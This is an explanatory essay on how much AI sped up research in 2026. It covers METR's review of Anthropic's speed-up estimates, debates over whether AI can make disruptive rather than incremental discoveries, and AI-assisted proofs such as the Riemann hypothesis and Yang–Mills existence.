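Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the confidential version gave a central estimate just below two but allowed that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the report's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that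 Anthropic's July models had already crossed the factor-of-two threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is as much a forecast as a measurement, so it adds little to METR's evidence that AI has already doubled the pace.

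### Tuning, scale and new methods

The capability index rises whether developers improve a model by training it with more compute, tuning methods they already use, or replacing a method with a different one. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. But its estimates of algorithmic progress are redacted, so the public can't tell how much of the acceleration came from tuning and how much from new methods.

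In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under three, mostly by combining dozens of modest improvements. AI agents are well suited to this kind of sustaining innovation because each test is short and the score is a number. But 4o4-ai, summarizing an analysis of the contest, cautions that agents may have seen the winning ideas in their training data, that the public record leaves out failed attempts, and that what helps a small model may not help a very large one.

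Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson and colleagues found in 2025 that the efficiency gained from better algorithms depends heavily on model size. Their paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, starts from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models to see how much worse the models became, and found that these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that innovations they hadn't tested added less than another tenfold, for a combined gain of less than 100-fold.

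Most of the missing gain came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google researchers introduced it in 2017, and it replaced an earlier design called the LSTM. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with compute. They projected that advantage to the largest models of 2023, added the other innovations, and could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the transformer.

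For people who build language models, the transformer was disruptive in the paradigm sense, because it displaced the design they had been working on. Someone who studies machine learning as a whole might see it as one neural network replacing another. Over that decade, at least for large models, this single replacement contributed more than all the tuning, so speeding up only the tuning would have missed the largest gain.

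The result also suggests why AI might help less with replacing designs than with improving them. An agent that runs thousands of small experiments will readily find a better setting for an existing design, but it could easily reject a new design whose advantage appears only at large scale. Large tests use scarce compute. Researchers can partly get round this by testing a design at several small sizes and projecting the trend, as Gundlach and colleagues did. An agent could do the same if it had enough compute and recognised which designs were worth testing further despite poor early results.

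This kind of judgement seems to be improving. In an internal Anthropic experiment described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude tried to choose a better next step than a human researcher had at difficult points in real projects. Its success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. However, choosing the next step within a project is easier than choosing a new direction for a field, and people may have chosen unusually badly at the points tested. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

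People also introduced the reasoning training that accelerated progress in 2024. The public evidence therefore suggests that AI greatly speeds up experiments and engineering, but there is no public example of AI coming up with a change as important as the transformer. The lack of one is weak evidence about what AI can do, because Anthropic would have good commercial reasons to keep such a discovery secret.

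### Fields that need physical experiments

The same tools won't speed up other sciences as much. If AI made all the non-physical work ten times as fast, as in Cotra's estimate for Anthropic's researchers, a project that spent 80% of its time on trials in patients would be only 1.2 times as fast.

These fields also have fewer ways to score results automatically. An AI company can run a new model on hundreds of tests overnight, whereas a materials laboratory may have to make a sample, age it for months and then debate why it cracked. Even within computing, the doubled pace may not apply to problems where experts disagree about what counts as a good answer. METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

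Faster AI research can help chemists even if chemistry remains different from AI research. A better model becomes available to thousands of laboratories almost at once, and each can use it to plan experiments, write software or control equipment. The benefit would come later than in AI research and would depend on how much of the work remains physical.

Mathematics is at the opposite extreme from medicine because a computer can check a formal proof without a laboratory, and usually with far less compute than testing a new method on a large language model. A proof that passes is correct however unfamiliar its ideas are, so an AI system can search for proofs without people first agreeing that its approach is promising.

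## Discoveries made by AI, and what kind they are

In 2026 AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and Anthropic announced that its agents had made a discovery in molecular biology. These results can test the common claim that AI can only fill gaps in what people already know. If the claim is right, AI could greatly speed up sustaining innovation and still leave disruptive innovation, in the paradigm sense, to people.

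### Why some people expected no AI Einstein

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made the best-known version of the argument in his 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*. Wolf had excelled as a student and was disappointed to find himself an average researcher. He concluded that the two roles need almost opposite habits. A student answers questions with known answers, while a scientist who changes a field asks something that others missed, or doubts something in all the textbooks. Language models learn from what people have written, and developers train them to give answers that people approve of. Wolf therefore expected them to become excellent at a student's work but rarely to question what they have learned. He noted that even the hardest exams for AI consist of questions with known answers.

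Wolf's argument allows for AI that solves extremely hard problems, as long as someone else has stated them. An AI proof of a famous conjecture therefore doesn't refute him, though it does refute the claim that AI can only repeat its training data.

A good theory also applies to cases its author never considered, as Nelson and colleagues pointed out with germ theory, while a model fitted to data often fails on unfamiliar cases. In *The Death Of The Scientist*, the physicist and astrobiologist Sara Walker (2025) makes a similar point about AlphaFold. AlphaFold works well for proteins made from the 20 or so amino acids that life on Earth uses, but to predict proteins made from the hundreds of others found in meteorites, it would need data that don't exist. It also predicts a protein's final shape without explaining the physics of folding.

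### A third way to go beyond the data

People often say that AI can interpolate but not extrapolate. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks these two categories leave out the most interesting case, which he calls hyperpolation. Suppose a baker knows how a cake turns out after 30 minutes at 160, 180 and 200 degrees. Predicting the result at 170 degrees is interpolation, and at 220 it is extrapolation. Predicting the result after 45 minutes is hyperpolation, because the baker has never varied the time.

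Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, defines all three with weighted sums of the known cases:

new case = w₁ × case 1 + w₂ × case 2 + …, where the weights add up to 1

- In interpolation, some set of weights between 0 and 1 gives the new case. For 170 degrees, the baker can use half of 160 and half of 180.
- In extrapolation, the sum works only if some weights fall outside that range. For 220 degrees, the baker can use 2 × 200 − 1 × 180.
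- In hyperpolation, no weights work. Every known cake took 30 minutes, so every weighted sum also gives 30 minutes.

Ord argues that it can be possible to infer something about a direction in which nothing has ever varied, because the whole is sometimes simpler than the part people have seen. His example is the wavy curve cos(√(x² + 400)), where the number 400 looks arbitrary. Replacing 400 with y² gives an equation with no arbitrary number, which describes circular ripples like those a stone makes in a pond. The original curve is a straight slice through these ripples, 20 units from the centre.

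Ord's scientific examples of hyperpolation include quantum mechanics, Mendel's laws of inheritance and non-Euclidean geometry, which he thinks added new directions to the space of scientific ideas. Hyperpolation is therefore closer to disruptive innovation than extrapolation is, but it isn't the same thing, since non-Euclidean geometry left all of Euclid's theorems true under his assumptions.

In 2024 Ord thought that AI systems were poor at hyperpolation, and he took their apparent lack of new results in mathematics or science as a sign of it. That evidence is out of date, and his paper also contains two reasons to think the weakness might not last.

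The hard part of exploring unfamiliar ideas is telling the good ones from the bad. Evolution did this without foresight, because mutations changed organisms in random directions and the environment tested every change. Proof-checking programs can test AI's proofs in mathematics, but most sciences have nothing like them.

The other reason comes from AI systems that turn a photograph into a short film. A photograph contains no information about change over time, so extending it into a film is hyperpolation. But the systems learned to do this from many films, probably mostly by interpolating between them. Similarly, an AI system that had read how thousands of mathematicians generalised their ideas might learn how to generalise new ones. So even if AI only interpolates among its training examples, that may be a poor guide to how original its results can be.

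### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers get rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula predicts how many there are up to any given number. It predicts about 78,628 primes up to one million, and there are 78,498. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis which implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of that number, which for a million is 1,000. Computers had confirmed more than ten trillion cases of his hypothesis, but nobody had proved it.

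On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with Claude, of the hypothesis and of a more general version. He released it only in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. It filled about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran the checks himself. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that every file passed and that a second, independently written checker found no errors. The organisations behind Lean had also confirmed the proof by the next day.

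The proof draws heavily on existing theory. After a very early look, Terence Tao thought it used the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, which connects number theory to other parts of mathematics (Tao, 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it drew on most of the number theory of the past 50 years (quoted in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

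It may also contain a new method. Alpöge says he chose the starting point, an argument that Sergei Stepanov had used to prove a simpler relative of the hypothesis. One ingredient of that argument has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating it with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. The number of links was the square root of the range of numbers under study, so a range of a million would need a thousand links. Alpöge found the suggestion astonishing. Other specialists can't yet judge it, and one told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a series on mathematics and AI, that Alpöge's description "reads like it was written by an insane person".

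Alpöge contributed more than people did to many other AI proofs. He had worked with Claude for months, whereas most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came, according to Torres, from a single prompt. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) could not tell how much of Alpöge's success came from his skill with AI and how much from better models and more computing power.

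The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was one of the greatest breakthroughs in mathematics, but so far it is a sustaining innovation. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". The proof established the conclusions of all these theorems, which strengthened existing number theory. A disproof would have been more disruptive, because it would have removed the foundation of that work.

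The proof also weakens the claim that AI's results hold only for cases similar to its training data. A neural network fitted to trillions of known cases could still have been wrong about the next one, but the proof covers infinitely many cases. AI can therefore produce general knowledge when it writes arguments instead of fitting curves. A theorem still differs from a theory of nature, because it follows from its assumptions and needs no experiments.

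### A counterexample and a foundation for physics

In December an unreleased Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves every point in a space, such as a rotation. When a globe spins, the points on its axis stay on the axis, which makes the axis an invariant subspace. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every operator of a certain well-behaved kind leaves some smaller part of the space in place in this way, even when the space has infinitely many dimensions. (The space has to be a Hilbert space, the kind that quantum mechanics uses.)

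*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an AI model settled the problem in the negative by building a counterexample in a five-page paper. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer checks. People had posed the question decades earlier and had built counterexamples in less well-behaved spaces in the 1980s, so many mathematicians already considered a negative answer possible. The result ends the search for a theorem covering all operators and gives people a reason to ask which operators do have invariant subspaces, which is new work within the same theory.

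In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that the equations of quantum Yang–Mills theory define a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used it for about half a century, but nobody had proved this before. The proof covers the pure version of the theory, which leaves out matter. This result solves half of a problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million-dollar prize since 2000. The other half, proving that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, was still unsolved in late November.

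A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof. But Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), writing for the committee in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof rests on. Credit matters for classifying the result as well as for fairness, because a reader who didn't know about the earlier work would overestimate how much of the method was new. The proof is clearly a sustaining breakthrough, because it gives a firmer mathematical basis to a theory that physicists already trusted and can go on using as before.

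### A pattern in DNA

On 23 September, Anthropic described a laboratory where Claude agents read papers and propose hypotheses, which human scientists test by experiment. In 21 hours, a system of 950 agents found a repeating pattern in the DNA around an enzyme. Biologists already knew the enzyme, but Anthropic said nobody had reported the pattern. It compared the finding to the repeats that led to CRISPR gene editing.

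Some biologists were annoyed. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, a Japanese version of an article by James O'Donnell, describes a widely shared post by a biologist who said that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. Critics also pointed to earlier research on the subject and accused Anthropic of exaggerating.

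The history of CRISPR supports the biologist. Japanese researchers noticed strange repeats in bacterial DNA in 1987. Twenty years later, experiments showed that the repeats belong to an immune system, and five years after that, Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed that it could cut DNA wherever they chose. Most odd patterns don't lead to anything like CRISPR, but if the new one turns out to be equally important, Anthropic's agents have reached the stage that people reached in 1987.

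Still, choosing one promising pattern from millions of DNA sequences is useful, and 21 hours is fast. The agents had more freedom here than in the mathematical cases because they formed the hypothesis themselves. That makes this result the most direct test of Wolf's claim, but it is also the least impressive of the four. Wolf used CRISPR as an example of what he doubted AI could do, but he meant the idea of using the system to edit genes, which came long after the discovery of the repeats.

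### Answers, methods and questions

Solving a famous problem, inventing a method and asking a question that creates a new field are different achievements, but people often treat the first as proof of the other two.

| Result | Who asked the question | Method | New theory or field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann, in 1859 | Combines existing theory, possibly with a new technique | None so far |
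| Invariant subspaces | Mathematicians, decades ago | A new counterexample | None so far |
| Yang–Mills theory | Clay Mathematics Institute, in 2000 | Builds on earlier human work | None, and supports an existing theory |
| DNA pattern | Claude agents, on biological problems | Search through known sequences | None so far |

Other AI results of 2026 vary in how new their methods are. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with a lot of help from AI, proved that the equations for a flowing liquid can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite after a finite time. Tao notes that the proof followed one of the routes experts had expected. It starts from an approximate solution found by computer and shows that an exact one lies nearby. By contrast, specialists who worked through an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis found more to build on. One called its implications "staggering",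 according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

In May an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the eminent mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. At least where models can check their answers, this counts against Wolf's expectation that they will agree with what they have read. But Erdős had asked the question, and Tim Gowers, another mathematician, observed that the solution used difficult mathematics that people had developed.

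The three achievements can also be hard to separate. Around 1830, Évariste Galois worked on the old problem of which equations can be solved with a certain kind of formula. To answer it, he used what mathematicians now call groups, which became a basic part of algebra and later of physics. Other mathematicians took decades to see how much he had done. Wolf therefore puts too much emphasis on asking new questions, because an answer to an old question can introduce a new framework. If the Riemann proof contains one, nobody could be expected to have found it within a few weeks.

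### Whether people need to understand the proof

Mathematicians disagree about how much the Riemann proof achieved. Kit Yates compares it with Move 37, a 2016 move by DeepMind's Go program that professional players had thought was a mistake. He expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them at perhaps the hardest kind of mental work.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, take nearly the opposite view. They think people must be able to share and follow a proof and, above all, gain insight from it, and they don't think 17 million lines of code qualify. Brian Conrad, a number theorist, called it "completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof without fully understanding it.

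Persiflage disagrees with Conrad and concludes that work on the hypothesis can now begin. He borrows an analogy from another mathematician, Daniel Litt, who compared mathematics to a library containing every possible book. In Persiflage's version, Alpöge found the book with the proof and took it off the shelf, so everyone can now try to read it. Persiflage later conceded that this makes Alpöge sound too passive.

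How much people need to understand the proof depends on what they want to do with it. Someone whose theorem assumed the Riemann hypothesis can drop the assumption today without reading the Lean proof, but anyone who wants to use the method on a different problem has to understand it. Proofs that nobody understands can therefore help sustaining work at once, while any disruptive effect would probably come only after someone explains them. It might come sooner if AI systems could reuse the method themselves.

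Work on explaining the proof is moving faster than the first headlines suggested. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written version ran to 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge later called his earlier figure of more than 250,000 a joke. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, rewrote the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length. Rubinstein has used AI to draft a 265-page guide in more classical language, though its version of the argument still depends on 13 statements it doesn't prove.

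A short proof can still be hard to learn from. Kevin Buzzard, who has done much to promote Lean, said a few days after the announcement that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". McBurnett (2026) quotes this in *After the heroes* and also cites a lecture in which Tao urged mathematicians to give less credit for finding a proof first and more for digesting it. Sanderson (2026) proposes in *If math is more than proof* that universities reward explanations that show where the ideas come from, just as they have rewarded new proofs.

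These proposals describe a bottleneck like the backlog of untested hypotheses in laboratories. In mathematics, AI has made finding and checking proofs much faster, so the slow step is now working out what the proofs mean. AI may speed that up too, but written explanations need their own checks. Torres describes a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's result on fluids does not correspond to the written proof. The theorem is correct, but a reader of the written version could learn an argument that no computer had checked.

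People also disagree about who deserves credit for AI discoveries, though the answer doesn't affect whether a discovery is sustaining or disruptive. OpenAI publishes its results under the company's name, Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, and DeepMind's researchers publish under their own names. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for people. David Holmes, who helped write it, told Quanta Magazine that authorship used to combine several things, including having the idea, writing the text and being able to answer questions about it. Alpöge and Claude split these between them.

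### Training a model only on the past

Demis Hassabis has proposed testing whether a model that knows only the physics of 1911 can work out general relativity, which would compare AI directly with Einstein. General relativity is a good choice because physicists could check the AI's theory against a known measurement instead of judging whether it seemed original. Astronomers in 1911 knew that Mercury's orbit turned by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicted, and Einstein's theory gave that number without any adjustment.

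The wording of the problem would determine what the test measured. If developers asked for a theory of gravity that is consistent with special relativity and explains Mercury's orbit, they would have supplied the question themselves, and success would be little evidence for or against Wolf's claim. A harder version would give the model the literature and have it identify the flaws itself. The cut-off date also matters, because by 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, so the model would start partway to the answer. A cut-off in 1900 would remove that help.

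The practical problems are just as serious. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers now use to train a leading model, so a model that failed might only have had too little training text. Later knowledge can leak in through modern introductions to old books or misdated texts. Developers also improve models by training them on thousands of practice problems, and people today would have to write these without including modern ideas.

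Some researchers have started building such models. Ranke-4B, a family of language models announced in late 2025, includes one trained only on text up to 1913, but it is far too small to be expected to discover new physics. Owen and Bye's experiment with an unseen training technique applies the same idea to recent research and needs no special model. A better version would use dozens of recent discoveries from different fields, some sustaining and some disruptive, and compare how often models reached each kind.

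### What famous successes leave out

Stories about discoveries can't show how often AI succeeds. OpenAI's models produced 377 results, which would be a success rate of about 38% if they tried 1,000 problems, but less than 1% if they tried 40,000. Either rate would be remarkable, but a mathematician deciding whether to use AI on a particular problem would want to know which is closer to the truth.

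Companies also choose which successes to announce, and the famous problems AI has solved might be ones that happened to suit it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that the Riemann hypothesis ends this doubt because for decades people had named it in advance as a sign of very advanced AI. His argument is a strong reply to anyone who thinks AI solves only easy problems, but it doesn't extend to disruptive innovation, since people can't name in advance a question that nobody has thought of.

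This biases the list of AI's achievements. When AI solves a problem that has been famous for a century, everyone can see the same day that the result matters. A new framework proposed by AI would have no such reputation, and most experts might ignore it, as most geologists ignored Wegener. The results of 2026 would therefore look mostly sustaining even if AI had also produced the beginning of something disruptive. The first of these big results came in May, so people have had little time to notice a disruptive one.

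The cases are also far from typical. Alpöge is an expert in the field, works at an AI company and used a model that the public doesn't have. Most scientists ask AI for help with parts of a project, and outside mathematics they can rarely check a strange idea within hours.

AI companies could make their successes much more informative by publishing a list of problems and the computing budget before their models attempt them, then reporting every failure. The list could include open-ended tasks, such as finding a question worth asking in a given field. Specialists could check after five or ten years which questions had led to useful results.
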